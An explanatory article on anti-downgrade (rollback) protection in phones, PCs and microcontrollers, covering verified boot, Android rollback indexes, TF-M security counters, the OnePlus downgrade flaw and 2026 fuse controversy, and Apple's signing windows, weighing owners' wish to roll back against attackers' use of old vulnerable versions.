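# User rollback rights and anti-downgrade protection in secure devices

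## Why devices refuse older software and why owners want it back

Anti-downgrade protection, which makers also call rollback protection or anti-rollback, is any mechanism that makes a phone, computer or other device refuse software that is genuine but out of date. It exists because old software has publicly known security holes, which an attacker could use again by reinstalling an old version. Returning a device to an earlier version for any reason is a rollback. When an attacker does it to reopen holes that later versions fixed, it is a downgrade attack. Owners also want rollbacks, usually because an update broke or removed something, but a device that refuses an attacker's old version will often refuse the owner's too. Phones, PCs and small embedded devices all have this problem in some form. A personal AI agent would have it too if its owner wanted to undo a change in its values but keep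 the security fixes that came with that change.

### What a signature proves

Software for these devices comes as an image, a file that holds a complete copy of the operating system or one of its parts. Before release, the maker signs the image by computing its hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and combining the hash with a secret key to produce a signature. Devices leave the factory with a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If the check succeeds, the image came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody has altered it since it was signed.

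A device can run this check when it installs an update and again each time it starts. The first software to run at start-up is the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Bootloader overview*, part of Google's documentation for phone makers, the bootloader prepares the memory, verifies the sections of storage that hold the kernel, and only then loads and starts the kernel. The whole chain of such checks is called verified boot. It begins with a key or piece of code that the hardware protects from change, and each stage checks the next before handing over control. Android has had a form of this since version 4.4, according to the project's *Verified Boot*, but a phone with altered software only showed a warning until version 7.0 began to enforce the check strictly.

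Checking a whole operating system before every start is slow. Chromium's *Verified Boot*, an early design document for Google's laptop system, put the delay at five seconds or more on the small laptops of the day, which its engineers thought intolerable. They chose instead to check each block of data as the system reads it, using a tree of hashes whose top hash the system already trusts. Android checks its large partitions the same way.

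Nothing in this chain checks the date, so a signature that was valid on release day is still valid years later, even after the software's flaws are well known. One OnePlus phone update from 2017 carried a certificate valid until September 2042. The Update Framework's *Security*, which sets out principles for safe update systems, therefore treats "freshness" as separate from trust in the maker and the integrity of the file. To have freshness, a system must never accept files older than those it has already seen, and must be able to detect when something is preventing it from getting newer ones.

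### A downgrade attack in three versions

Suppose a maker releases version 1 of a phone's system with a hole that lets anyone with a cable get past the lock screen. Version 2 closes the hole. Version 3 keeps it closed but brings a new design and drops a feature. An attacker then gets a phone running version 3 to install an unmodified copy of version 1. The signature check succeeds because the maker signed version 1, the phone restarts normally, and the attacker can use a cable to get past the lock screen.

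An attacker can install a genuine old version of a device's firmware that has a known vulnerability, without forging anything or finding a new flaw. *RFC 9124*, a document on firmware updates for small connected devices from the internet standards body IETF, lists this among its threats as an "old, but valid" image. It adds a variant that is harder to catch. Suppose a device has been offline since version 1, and version 3 is now current. When the device reconnects, the attacker sends it version 2, which has a known vulnerability of its own. A check against the installed version won't catch this, because version 2 is newer than version 1.

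### The OnePlus flaw of 2017

Hay (2017), in *OnePlus OTAs*, showed the attack working on phones in everyday use ("OTA" stands for over-the-air update). The flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2017-5948, affected five models, from the OnePlus One to the 3T.

OnePlus signed its updates, and its phones checked the signature twice, once in the running system and once in recovery mode, the minimal environment that installs the update. The phone then ran a script from inside the update package. In Google's packages for the Nexus 6P, the script stopped if the package's build date was older than the installed system's. The OnePlus script checked only that the package was for the right model. Hay found that a second possible safeguard, a version field that the bootloader can compare at start-up, was set to zero.

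OnePlus could not have fixed the flaw just by writing a better script for its next release, because each package contains its own script and an attacker could choose an old package. The phone itself has to check whether the package is too old, or it has to stop trusting the key that signed it. Hay mentions that a maker can do the latter by changing its update keys with every release.

For the demonstration, Hay used a OnePlus 3T running version 4.1.3 with a locked bootloader, which should start only the maker's own software. He installed the official version 4.0.1, then used a flaw that OnePlus had since fixed to take full control of the phone. The installation did not trigger a factory reset, so a real attacker could have reached the owner's data. Someone holding the phone could load the old package through recovery mode, although on the 3 and 3T a password required at start-up blocked this.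 An attacker could also deliver the package over the network, because OnePlus sent its updates unencrypted. Aleph Research's *OnePlus OTA Lack of TLS Vulnerability* explains that the signature still kept out forged updates, but not genuine old ones. The owner would have seen an ordinary update notice and tapped the restart button.

Aleph Research's *OnePlus OTA Downgrade Vulnerability* (2017) rates the flaw critical, while *CVE-2017-5948* (2017), the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it medium, at 5.9 out of 10. The lower rating is defensible for the flaw alone, since a downgrade by itself steals nothing and the attacker needs either the phone or a position on its network. But a downgrade could remove every fix made since the oldest package still in circulation. Hay's team reported the flaw to OnePlus on 26 January 2017, offered extra time in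 April but got no reply, and published on 11 May, when the flaw was still unpatched.

A related flaw shows that even the newest release of a system can be a downgrade. OnePlus maintained two editions of its system, HydrogenOS for China and OxygenOS for the rest of the world, and either could be installed over the other. On the OnePlus 3T, the newest regular HydrogenOS had security fixes up to December 2016, while the newest OxygenOS had them up to March 2017. An attacker could therefore remove three months of fixes from an up-to-date OxygenOS phone by installing the latest HydrogenOS.

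### From a temporary break-in to a permanent one

Google's stated reason for rollback protection involves an attacker who already controls the phone, unlike Hay's, who comes from outside. The Android Open Source Project describes an attacker who has exploited a kernel vulnerability but would lose control at the next restart. Verified boot would detect tampering with the system files, so he instead copies a genuine older version of Android onto the phone. Its signature is valid, so the phone passes every check when it restarts. He then exploits a vulnerability in the older version to gain lasting control of the phone, including the ability to turn off updates.

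The Chromium engineers considered a similar case, in which an attacker restores an old system image with its matching hashes, then changes the user's settings so that the browser opens a malicious page at startup. The signature cannot cover those settings because the user has to be able to change them. Each restart therefore leads to a new break-in, and the automatic updater can repair the laptop only if it acts before the browser opens the page. The engineers acknowledge that their verified boot would not easily catch this, since the laptop looks like one that has merely missed some updates. Windows Downdate, a 2024 attack, similarly rolled back parts of fully updated PCs.

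In both accounts the intruder needs a fresh and probably expensive hole only once. After the rollback he can live off old, published ones.

### Owner, thief and intruder

A request to install version 1 may come from the owner, meaning the person entitled to control the device, from a thief holding it, or from a remote intruder who has taken over the running system. The hardware can detect a pressed button, a correct passcode or a command from a program with high privileges, but the wrong person can supply any of these. It therefore cannot verify that the request comes from the owner.

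A button press is good evidence that a request did not come from a remote intruder, provided the press is real. Chromium requires a special circuit on its laptops to check this, because a remote process can hijack a keyboard and send false keystrokes. The circuit contains a latch that flips when the keyboard's controller leaves its unchangeable factory code, and only a particular key combination resets it. A user can enter developer mode, in which the laptop runs software that Google did not sign, only while the latch shows that the controller is still on the factory code. This establishes that somebody is at the keyboard, but not who it is.

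A passcode works better against a thief, but not against everyone who might hold the device. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) includes among its threats an unlocked phone under the control of "an authorized but different user", and gives an abusive partner and a border check as examples. A remote intruder may also have recorded the passcode as the owner typed it. High privileges are, if anything, a sign that the user is not the owner, because few owners have them on their own phones and a successful intruder does.

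Chromium's *Developer Mode* ranks attackers. It does not try to stop one who has tools and prolonged possession of a laptop, because that person could replace the firmware chip in about five minutes. It calls the attacker with no physical access the most dangerous, because that attacker can reach a very large number of machines. On this reasoning, requiring proof of physical presence is worthwhile even though it lets some thieves through, since a thief steals one laptop at a time.

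The right defence also depends on whom the designer counts as an attacker. If the threat to the device that has been offline for months comes from the network, the IETF document recommends showing the user an expiry date and asking for confirmation. If the user is the attacker, it suggests a check with a trusted server, which takes the decision away from whoever is holding the device, usually the owner.

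Makers disagree about whether downgrade protection should also restrict the owner. Hay lists three things an attacker may want from a downgrade: the user's data, the ability to run code on the device, and an unlocked device free of the maker's restrictions. Owners very often want the third as well. Hay observed in 2017 that Apple defended the iPhone against all three, while Google did not count the third as a threat on its Nexus and Pixel phones, which owners could unlock anyway. Mayrhofer and colleagues at Google describe Android as a system in which the user, the platform and the app developer must all consent to an action, so any one of them can veto it. Applied to rollback, this rule means the platform could block an owner who wants older software. The Chromium document on verified boot takes the opposite position, stating that "Users will always own their computers."

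### What owners want back

Most owners who want older software back have mundane reasons. Android Authority's *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), an angry opinion piece about the company's decision that year to block downgrades in hardware, mentions a bug that drains the battery, a graphics driver that clashes with certain programs, and the loss of a feature the owner liked. An update can also slow an older phone or rearrange screens its owner could use without looking. Some owners want to install software of their choice, often because the maker has stopped supporting the device but a volunteer project still supports it. The article also concedes that without protection, a thief could roll a phone back to get past its lock screen.

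Research supports the complaint that updates bundle fixes with unwanted changes. Vaniea and Rashidi, in *Tales of Software Updates*, note that updates repair bugs but also alter features and the interface, and that people avoid updates they expect to dislike. Vaniea, Rader and Wash, in *Betrayed By Updates*, interviewed non-expert Windows users and found that bad experiences with updates led them to refuse later ones, including security fixes. *Out of the Loop*, by Wash, Rader and colleagues, starts from the premise that some updates are unwelcome and compares what 37 Windows 7 users wanted with what their computers were doing. If people skip updates because they fear being stuck with the result, then a ban on rollback itself does some harm to security. This is a reasonable inference, but the studies examined the decision to install updates, not the chance to undo them.

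The IETF document also counts an unwanted update as a threat. In its example, an owner buys a device for features A, B and C, and the manufacturer issues an update that removes A. If a safety system relied on A, the update may have created a danger. Under the document's terms, any party that changes a device's behaviour without approval from its owner, or from the operator the owner has hired, has gained a privilege it should not have. The document therefore calls for devices to reject old firmware and to respect an owner who has not agreed to new firmware.

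Owners who have no official way to return to older software look for security holes instead. Chromium's engineers gave this as a reason to permit modified software, since developers would otherwise break verified boot to get it. Researchers found a way around Google's boot checks on the Chromecast with Google TV, a small television device, that hobbyists could use to install their own software. 9to5Google reported that Google closed the hole and turned on anti-rollback so that nobody could reopen it. The site advised anyone who wanted to modify a Chromecast not to install the update. Google had a serious reason to close the hole, because the official way of unlocking an Android device erases the owner's private data first and this method did not.

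In the three-version example, the owner who dislikes version 3 would be happy with version 2, which has no known hole. Only the attacker needs version 1. A rule against all downgrades stops both of them, while a rule against going below version 2 stops only the attacker, at least until someone finds a hole in version 2. The conflict therefore narrows to which older versions may run, at whose request, and with access to what. Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, as Hay described them in 2017, were lenient about which versions could run but strict about what those versions could access. An owner could install an older system after unlocking the phone by hand, but unlocking erased everything stored on it, even if the owner only wanted last month's battery life back.

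## Counters that record the oldest version a device will accept

A maker can block version 1 but still allow version 2 by giving every release a security level number and having each device remember the highest level it has run. That level is the device's minimum accepted version, and the device will not install or start a release with a lower level. The level need not rise every time the version number the owner sees does. If versions 2 and 3 both carry level 2, a phone on version 3 will still accept version 2. How far back an owner can go depends on how often the maker raises the level and whether anything can lower the number stored on the device.

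### How Android compares the numbers

Android phones do this with Android Verified Boot (AVB), code that Google supplies for phone makers to build into their bootloaders. A phone stores its kernel, main system and hardware drivers in separate partitions. According to the code's manual, the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, a small signed file called vbmeta lists the expected hash of each partition. It also holds a rollback index, the number for the image's security level. An attacker cannot raise the index in an old image, because any change to vbmeta invalidates its signature.

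A phone can have several rollback indexes. The vbmeta file can delegate a partition to a second key, so that another company can sign and update that partition on its own schedule, and the partition then has its own index. At each start the bootloader checks the signature on vbmeta and compares every index in the image with the number the phone has stored in the same position. A locked phone starts the image only if

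rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for every n.

Suppose the phone has stored [43, 103]. It will start an image with [43, 103] or [44, 103], but not one with [44, 102], because each number must be at least as high as the stored one. This check therefore doesn't stop an owner from moving back and forth between two releases with the same indexes.

If the image fails, the bootloader looks for another copy of the system that passes. If there isn't one, the phone goes into a repair mode and must show the user that it has. The maker decides what repair mode looks like.

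### The trial period

Many Android phones can hold two copies of the system, in slots called A and B. The phone runs from one slot while an update goes into the other, and a restart switches between them. In the manual's example, slot A has the indexes [42, 101] and slot B has [43, 103]. If the phone was running from slot A when the update arrived in slot B, the stored numbers change as follows.

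| Moment | Stored on the phone | Slot A [42, 101] | Slot B [43, 103] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update installed, phone not yet restarted | [42, 101] | running | will start |
| First start from slot B | [42, 101] | would still start | running on trial |
| Slot B marked successful | [42, 101] | would still start | running |
| Next restart from slot B | [43, 103] | refused | running |

Slot A stops being acceptable only in the last row, where 42 is less than 43 and 101 is less than 103.

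AVB raises the stored numbers to match a slot only after the phone has marked that slot as successful. If the bootloader raised them the first time slot B started, a faulty update could ruin the phone, because slot B would not work and slot A would already be too old to start. The manual suggests that the bootloader raise the numbers at the first restart after the mark, so a phone that is rarely restarted could keep accepting the old system for weeks. An attacker could also take advantage of that delay.

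The trial doesn't help an owner who discovers a week later that the battery drains faster. Google supports a return to the old slot only when the new version doesn't work, and a version that starts properly counts as working even if it annoys the owner.

The manual also has a rule for operating systems that let people go back to the previous version. The stored number should be the highest one that still lets every startable slot start. In the example, that means the lower number from each pair, [42, 101], for as long as slot A holds the old system. If the next update overwrites slot A with a system at [44, 103], the stored numbers rise to [43, 103]. Both the owner and an attacker can therefore always go back one version. The bootloader also has to verify both slots at every start, which may slow startup. Google wrote an experimental version of this scheme and later deprecated it.

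### Memory that can be reset and fuses that cannot

An intruder who controls Android could set the stored index to zero if it were in an ordinary file. AVB requires tamper-evident storage, which lets the bootloader detect whether the operating system has altered the number. A common choice is replay-protected memory, a small area of the phone's flash storage that accepts a write only with a code computed from a secret key that Android does not have. The memory also counts its writes, and each code is valid for only one count. Without the count, an attacker could record the message that once stored 42 and send it again after the number had reached 43.

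Trusted software can still lower a number in replay-protected memory, and AVB specifies when it must do so. Unlocking the phone sets every stored index to zero, and so does locking it again. Unlocking requires a person to be present and erases the user's data. While the phone is unlocked, it will start even if its software's index is too low.

The opinion piece in Android Authority about OnePlus describes fuses as microscopic parts of the processor that a voltage spike can permanently change. The bootloader reads them at each start, and the pattern of blown fuses gives the minimum accepted version. Nobody can reset a blown fuse, including the owner and the maker. This rules out attacks on the reset procedure, but it also makes every increase in the minimum version permanent, even a mistaken one.

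Fuses can also run out, because a processor has a fixed supply and each increase in the minimum version uses some of them up. Makers that use fuses therefore have a reason to raise the minimum sparingly. AVB stores its indexes as 64-bit numbers, which no maker will exhaust.

### What Google requires of phone makers

Android 8 introduced rollback protection as an option. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo's rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reported in 2018 that Google had made it compulsory for phones launching with version 9. The compatibility rules, which a device must meet to count as Android, required ("MUST") makers to protect the partitions Android uses and to keep the minimum version in tamper-evident storage, but only recommended ("SHOULD") protection for parts with their own firmware, such as the modem and the camera. Older models that could not add verified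 boot through an update could be exempt.

XDA's writer could not see why the modem got the weaker rule, since attackers had exploited such firmware before. A developer from LineageOS, a version of Android built by volunteers, guessed that the reason was cost, because these parts load so early that small makers would have to pay for customised bootloaders to check them.

The requirement covers the mechanism, but the mechanism blocks nothing if the maker never raises the index. In AVB the index is 0 unless the maker sets it. If a phone stores 0 and receives only images marked 0, every version its maker has signed passes the check. Hay found a version field left at zero in this way on OnePlus phones in 2017. The AVB manual advises makers to raise the index regularly, so of two phones that comply with the 2018 wording, one could stop its owner from installing an older version while the other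 allows it.

### The security counter on small devices

Door locks, meters and sensors run on microcontrollers, chips with far less memory than a phone's. Many of them use MCUboot, an open-source bootloader, and Trusted Firmware-M (TF-M), security software for Arm's microcontroller designs. In *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, Ban describes Arm's design for these devices. Each firmware image carries a security counter that is separate from its version number, and the maker raises it only when a release fixes a security flaw. The signature has to cover the counter, but the existing header was almost full, so Ban proposed extending the signature to part of the data at the end of the image.

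Take a door lock whose firmware versions 1.0 and 1.1 carry counter 1. Version 1.2 fixes a security flaw and carries counter 2. Version 1.3 adds a feature but no security fix, so it also carries 2. A lock running 1.3 has stored 2. An owner who dislikes the new feature can go back to 1.2, because its counter equals the stored value, but not to 1.1, because its counter is lower. A lock still on 1.1 has stored 1, so it can go back to 1.0 or forward to 1.2 or 1.3.

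According to Trusted Firmware's task description, *Implement anti-rollback protection in MCUBoot*, the bootloader applies this rule when it installs an update and at every ordinary start. The startup check guards against an attacker who writes an old image directly into memory without using the updater.

Whether the lock gets a trial period depends on how it installs updates:

- If it swaps the old and new images and can swap them back, the stored counter rises only after the new software has run and confirmed that it is healthy. A lock moving from 1.1 to 1.2 can still return to 1.1 until then.
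- If it overwrites the old image, the counter can rise at once, because there is nothing left to return to.
- If it copies its software into working memory and runs it from there, the counter rises as soon as a valid image with a higher counter is in one of the slots. Under the rule as written, the old image loses its place before anyone knows whether the new one works.

Under Arm's hardware rules, only trusted software may raise the stored counter and, as with a fuse, nothing may lower it. The counter must keep its value without power for the life of the device. When it reaches its maximum it must stay there, because wrapping round to zero would make the device accept every old version.

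Some chips have no such counter. Ban allows the bootloader to compare the new image with the installed one instead, if the installed image is stored in the chip's own memory and the bootloader trusts the software running there. If the image is on a separate memory chip, an attacker with physical access to the device could replace the whole image, including the counter, which would make the comparison useless.

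### How often to raise the counter

Ban proposed this design on the TF-M mailing list in March 2019. The same day, David Brown (2019) of Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm chips, replied that no two releases should share a counter value.

Brown wanted devices to refuse anything earlier than the current version, because developers often don't know which of their fixes are security fixes. Suppose version 1.2.3 has a bug and 1.2.4 corrects it. Nobody thinks the bug matters for security, so both versions get the same counter value. Months later somebody works out how to exploit it. Every device on 1.2.4 will still accept 1.2.3, and the maker cannot change that without getting another release onto all of them. Under Brown's proposal, a maker who needed the old behaviour back could publish the old code again under a higher version number.

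Ban agreed that this would suit some products but found it rigid. He wrote that end users might find deliberate downgrades useful and that the hardware might not have room for so many increases. Brown had thought that Arm required 32-bit counters, but Ban pointed out that the specification called for a range of only 0 to 63 for trusted firmware and 0 to 255 for the rest. At one increase a month, a counter that stops at 63 lasts five years and three months, which is a short time for an electricity meter.

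Brown also worried that two unrelated numbers on every release would confuse people. He objected to the common belief that a device without a hardware counter has no protection. A bootloader can use software alone to refuse old versions that arrive through the ordinary update process. The hardware is needed against an attacker who can replace the image without going through the bootloader. Brown and Ban ended up leaving the policy to firmware makers. Ban suggested that the tool that prepares an image could derive the counter from the version number if the maker doesn't supply one, and Brown agreed that makers should have the choice.

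Brown is right that a shared counter will sometimes cover a version with an undiscovered hole. But under his rule, an owner could never go back to an older version without a new release from the maker. Ban's approach lets the owner go back to some older versions and lets the maker block them later. If somebody finds a hole in version 1.2 of the door lock that 1.3 happened to close, the maker can release 1.4 with counter 3. Locks that install 1.4 will refuse 1.2. They will also refuse 1.3, which was harmless, because a counter can only block all versions with lower values.

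### Reports from OnePlus owners

In January 2026, OnePlus phone owners discovered that the company had raised a number held in fuses without telling anyone. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Oneplus phone update introduces hardware anti-rollback*, people who had installed ColorOS 16.0.3.501 began to report on 18 January that they could not return to earlier versions. OnePlus phones in China now run ColorOS, which has shared its code with OnePlus's OxygenOS since 2021. After one owner tried to install ColorOS 15 on a OnePlus 13, the phone would start only in emergency download mode, a basic USB connection for repairs, and his repair tool could not find a program that worked with it.

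The next day a member of the XDA forum, where people discuss modifying phones, posted a warning with chat logs and notices from paid repair services. The post claimed that the update had blown a fuse in the processor, and that owners whose downgrade failed had needed a new motherboard. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) passed on a list from DroidWin, a site for phone modifiers:

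| ColorOS build said to blow the fuse | OnePlus models that receive it |
|---|---|
| 16.0.3.500 | Ace 5, Ace 5 Pro |
| 16.0.3.501 | 13, 13T |
| 16.0.3.503 | 15 |

DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* added that OnePlus had taken down its downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13 and then the OnePlus 12. Until that week, the company had helped customers downgrade.

The wiki's account, which comes from the XDA thread, explains why a refusal could leave a phone dead. The first code to run is in the processor's read-only memory. It loads the next stage of the bootloader, compares that stage's version number with the one recorded in the fuses, and stops if the number is too low. Because the rejected software is the bootloader itself, the phone can't try the other slot or show a message, as it can when AVB's later check fails with a working bootloader running. The repair programs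 for emergency download mode have their own version numbers, and the old ones fail the same test.

According to the wiki, the fuse blows after the newer firmware has started successfully, so an owner could use the phone for weeks without noticing and find out only by trying to downgrade. Some of the coverage wrongly described the attempted downgrade as the cause of the blown fuse.

The list of models was less reliable than it seemed. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* has a table of readings from 2 February, taken directly from the firmware files. It gives index 1 for the OnePlus 13, as expected, but also for the OnePlus 12, which the first reports had called safe. It gives 0 for the OnePlus 15, even for build 16.0.3.503, so either the early reports were wrong about that model or the tool that produced the readings missed something. danielspringer.at's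 *What ARB 1 means*, a note from a firmware archive that runs a similar check, says that the absence of a warning does not guarantee an index of 0.

### Google's one-way update for the Pixel 6

Google did this before OnePlus. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* recalls that Android 13, released in 2022, was a permanent upgrade for Pixel 6 phones. The update raised the bootloader's anti-rollback version because of a security vulnerability, and Google announced that it would. DroidWin counts two such updates for the Pixel 6 series.

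Owners could not return to the old system after installing either the Pixel or the OnePlus update. But Google gave a reason and described the effect, so owners who read its notice could decide whether to install the update. OnePlus owners learned about theirs from a forum, some after their phones had stopped working.

### What OnePlus confirmed

OnePlus answered on 27 January, in an email quoted in Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). It said that, to strengthen security, it had "temporarily paused" downgrades from builds numbered 16.0.2.50x to older ones. It said it would restore them in the next routine software update, and that until then customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its after-sales service. OnePlus also confirmed that the statement covered OxygenOS, although the first reports had found the change only in ColorOS.

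The statement did not mention fuses or dead phones. Those claims come from owners, repair services and people who read the firmware files. The claims are consistent with each other, and anyone with the file can repeat the index readings for the OnePlus 13, but OnePlus has not confirmed them. The company also gave the build numbers as 16.0.2.50x, while every report had 16.0.3.50x, which may be a slip.

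OnePlus gave no specific reason for its anti-rollback measures. One rumour was that a flaw let thieves wipe a stolen phone and sell it as a working one, and Android Authority noted that OnePlus had neither confirmed nor denied it. DroidWin asked why the measures were temporary if they made phones safer. In *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, Sattelberg expected owners to wait a month or two, but a flaw in an old bootloader would still be there after that time.

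### Whether downgrades came back

The evidence is thin and seems contradictory at first. An undated update to DroidWin's article reports that OnePlus had started releasing downgrade packages again, a few at a time, through its own downgrade tool. Yet the newer firmware still carried the raised number. In *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a thread on the forum of iodé, a privacy-focused version of Android, users report index 1 for the later OnePlus 13 builds 16.0.5.701 and 16.0.7.201. A user of a similar system wrote in *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?* that the latest official firmware also had index 1.

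The block on downgrades can be temporary even though a blown fuse is permanent. Once a OnePlus 13 has reached level 1, every build installed on it must include a bootloader marked 1 or higher, but the fuse does not restrict which version of Android runs on top. OnePlus could pair an older OxygenOS with a bootloader marked 1 and publish the result as a downgrade package. DroidWin's list of firmware with the raised index includes a build numbered 15.0.0.862, which suggests that the company did something like this. Having to rebuild its packages would also explain why OnePlus called the block temporary.

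An owner with such a package could return to Android 15, but still could not install an original package from before January or a volunteer-made system that includes the old bootloader. In the iodé thread, a helper tells a OnePlus 13 owner that he can install the project's system safely because its developers built it on firmware that already has index 1.

Some official downgrades probably returned, in a form that the fuses allow, but owners did not regain the freedom they had before the update. OnePlus has since made the rest of its promise harder to keep. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *It's official*, reported on 16 July that the company was leaving the United States and Europe and winding down OxygenOS, the system whose next routine update was supposed to restore downgrades.

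## Apple's signing of each installation

Apple uses a server to control whether its devices can install old software, whereas OnePlus used a fuse that nobody can reset. An iPhone or iPad needs Apple's approval every time it installs an operating system, and Apple approves an older version only for as long as it chooses, a period called the version's signing window. Macs follow the same procedure at their full security setting, but some have a lower setting that accepts a single signature that works on any Mac and does not expire.

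### The exchange with the server

Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the procedure, which the company calls system software authorization. It works in six steps:

1. The device has the files of the system it is about to install. A hash, which Apple calls a measurement, identifies each part, such as the bootloader, the kernel and the operating system image.
2. The device generates a random number for this installation only. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, and Apple (2026) now calls it an "anti-replay value" in its security guide.
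3. Apple's server receives the measurements, the nonce and the device's ECID, or Exclusive Chip Identification, a number that no other device has.
4. The server compares the measurements with those of the versions Apple currently permits. If they match none of them, it refuses and the installation fails.
5. If they match, the server signs the measurements and the ECID for that device and sends back the result.
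6. The device checks the answer and installs the system.

Draschbacher (2024), in *iOS Platform Security*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, writes the signed content as the system image, the ECID and the nonce together:

approval = signature by Apple over (measurements, ECID, nonce).

Suppose a phone with ECID A generates the nonce 5821 and gets approval to install iOS 26.5.1. An attacker who saves this approval can do little with it. If he changes one byte of the kernel, its measurement no longer matches the one in the approval. If he tries the approval on phone B, the ECID doesn't match. If he sends it to phone A again after Apple has withdrawn iOS 26.5.1, the phone has generated a new nonce, say 9034, but the approval contains 5821. He can't correct these values in the approval because he doesn't have Apple's signing key.

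The ECID identifies the chip but not the person making the request. Apple's server gives the same answer to the owner, a thief or an intruder, which avoids the problem of proving ownership but gives the owner no special treatment.

### Approvals that people could reuse

Apple's earlier approvals had no nonce. According to *APTicket*, a page that The iPhone Wiki's editors no longer update, people could save the approval for any version up to iOS 4.3.5 while Apple was still issuing it and use it after Apple had stopped. A developer known as Saurik ran a server that stored these approvals for iPhone owners and could answer a restore request in place of Apple's server.

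Starting with iOS 5, the device generated a random value for each restore, and Apple's server created a new approval instead of returning an existing one. A device without a valid approval went into recovery mode instead of starting normally.

This stopped the simple replay, but some gaps remained for years. On certain older devices, flaws in the startup code let people bypass the check. A later bug affected approvals that contained no nonce. The device did not treat the missing number as a mismatch, so old approvals could be replayed again. Apple can fix such mistakes in software it can update, but Draschbacher notes that a flaw in the first boot code, which is burned into the chip at the factory, can be removed only by making new chips.

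### Why an old version keeps running

Each time the device starts, it checks that Apple signed the approval and that the measurement of the software on its storage, combined with its ECID, matches what Apple signed. These checks don't change when Apple withdraws a version, so a phone already running iOS 26.5.1 still has a valid approval for it and will start as before, even without an internet connection.

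The end of a signing window therefore doesn't force anyone to update. iPhoneItalia's *Hai installato iOS 27?*, an Italian report on Apple's decision to stop signing iOS 26.6.2, told readers still using iOS 26 that they could stay there. But if the software on such a phone breaks and the owner has to reinstall it, Apple's server won't sign the version the phone was running, so the owner has to update to repair the phone.

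A saved copy of the old system is not enough to reinstall it. Apple distributes complete systems as IPSW restore files, which anyone can store on a computer, and a Mac can cache updates for other devices in the house. In both cases, the device must still contact Apple before it can finish installing any version, including the newest, because nobody can prepare an approval for a nonce that does not exist yet.

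### How long the window stays open

iOS 26 came out on 15 September 2025 with a new look, called Liquid Glass, that some owners disliked. Exactly one week later Apple stopped signing iOS 18.6.2, the version most of them would have gone back to, as Mendes, in *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6.2, blocking iOS 26 downgrades*, reported. Tom's Guide's *Apple just made it impossible to downgrade from iOS 26* (2025) dates the closure to 22 September. From then on, according to heise online's *Discontinued*, anyone who tried to return got an error message.

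The window was about as long for a small update with urgent fixes. Apple released iOS 26.5.2 on 29 June 2026 and marked it as important for security, having moved some fixes forward from iOS 26.6, citing the risk of AI-powered hacking. Hall (2026), in *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release*, reported on 7 July that Apple no longer signed iOS 26.5.1 or iOS 26.5. By Hall's account the new release had been out for a full week, which puts the end of the window on 6 or 7 July.

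Apple followed the same pattern when it stopped signing other iOS versions. MacRumors' *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.2.1* (2026) and *iOS 26.4 No Longer Signed by Apple, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 26.4.1* (2026) cover two small updates, and its *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026) covers the next major one.

| Version Apple withdrew | Newer release | Newer release came out | Apple stopped signing the old version | Length of window |
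|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.6.2 | iOS 26 | 15 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 7 days |
| iOS 26.2 | iOS 26.2.1 | late January 2026 | 2 February 2026 | about a week |
| iOS 26.4 | iOS 26.4.1 | about 8 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 | about a week |
| iOS 26.5.1 | iOS 26.5.2 | 29 June 2026 | 6 or 7 July 2026 | 7 or 8 days |
| iOS 26.6.2 | iOS 27 | 14 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 7 days |

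Apple also stopped signing iOS 26.4.2 in May 2026, about a week after iOS 26.5 came out, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.5 won’t let users downgrade to prior update any longer*. Tom's Guide says Apple usually waits one or two weeks, but in all of these cases it waited about one. Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out iOS 27.2.1, iPadOS 27.2.1, iOS 26.7.3, and more* (2026) reports that Apple released iOS 27.2.1 on 9 November, two weeks after iOS 27.2. If Apple again waited about a week, iOS 27.2 became impossible to install around 16 November.

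The week begins when Apple publishes the new release, not when the owner installs it. An owner who updates on the first day has seven days to change her mind, one who updates on the sixth has two, and one whose phone updates itself two weeks later has none. Owners who wait to hear whether others have problems therefore have less time to undo the update.

Going back is awkward even while Apple still signs the earlier version. Apple doesn't offer earlier versions on the phone itself, so the owner needs a Mac or a Windows PC and the right restore file. iPhoneItalia points out that a backup made on a newer version of iOS may need that version or a later one. An owner who made her last backup after updating may therefore have to choose between the old system and the contents of that backup.

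### What closes a window

9to5Mac's *iPhone users no longer able to downgrade to iOS 26.4* (2026) says Apple usually stops signing an old release because the new one has proved stable or fixes serious flaws in the old one. Security was clearly a reason in December 2025, when iOS 26.2 fixed two flaws that attackers had already exploited. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.1, here’s what that means* says such flaws become more dangerous once they are public, since more attackers may target phones that still have them.

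But Apple also stops signing older versions after releases with no announced security fix. Its release notes for iOS 26.4.1 mentioned only bug fixes, yet Apple stopped signing iOS 26.4 after a week. This is close to Brown's proposal that small devices refuse everything older than the current version, except that Apple allows an extra week. Under Ban's security counter, an owner could have gone back from iOS 26.4.1 to iOS 26.4 at any time, provided the bug fixes did not affect security.

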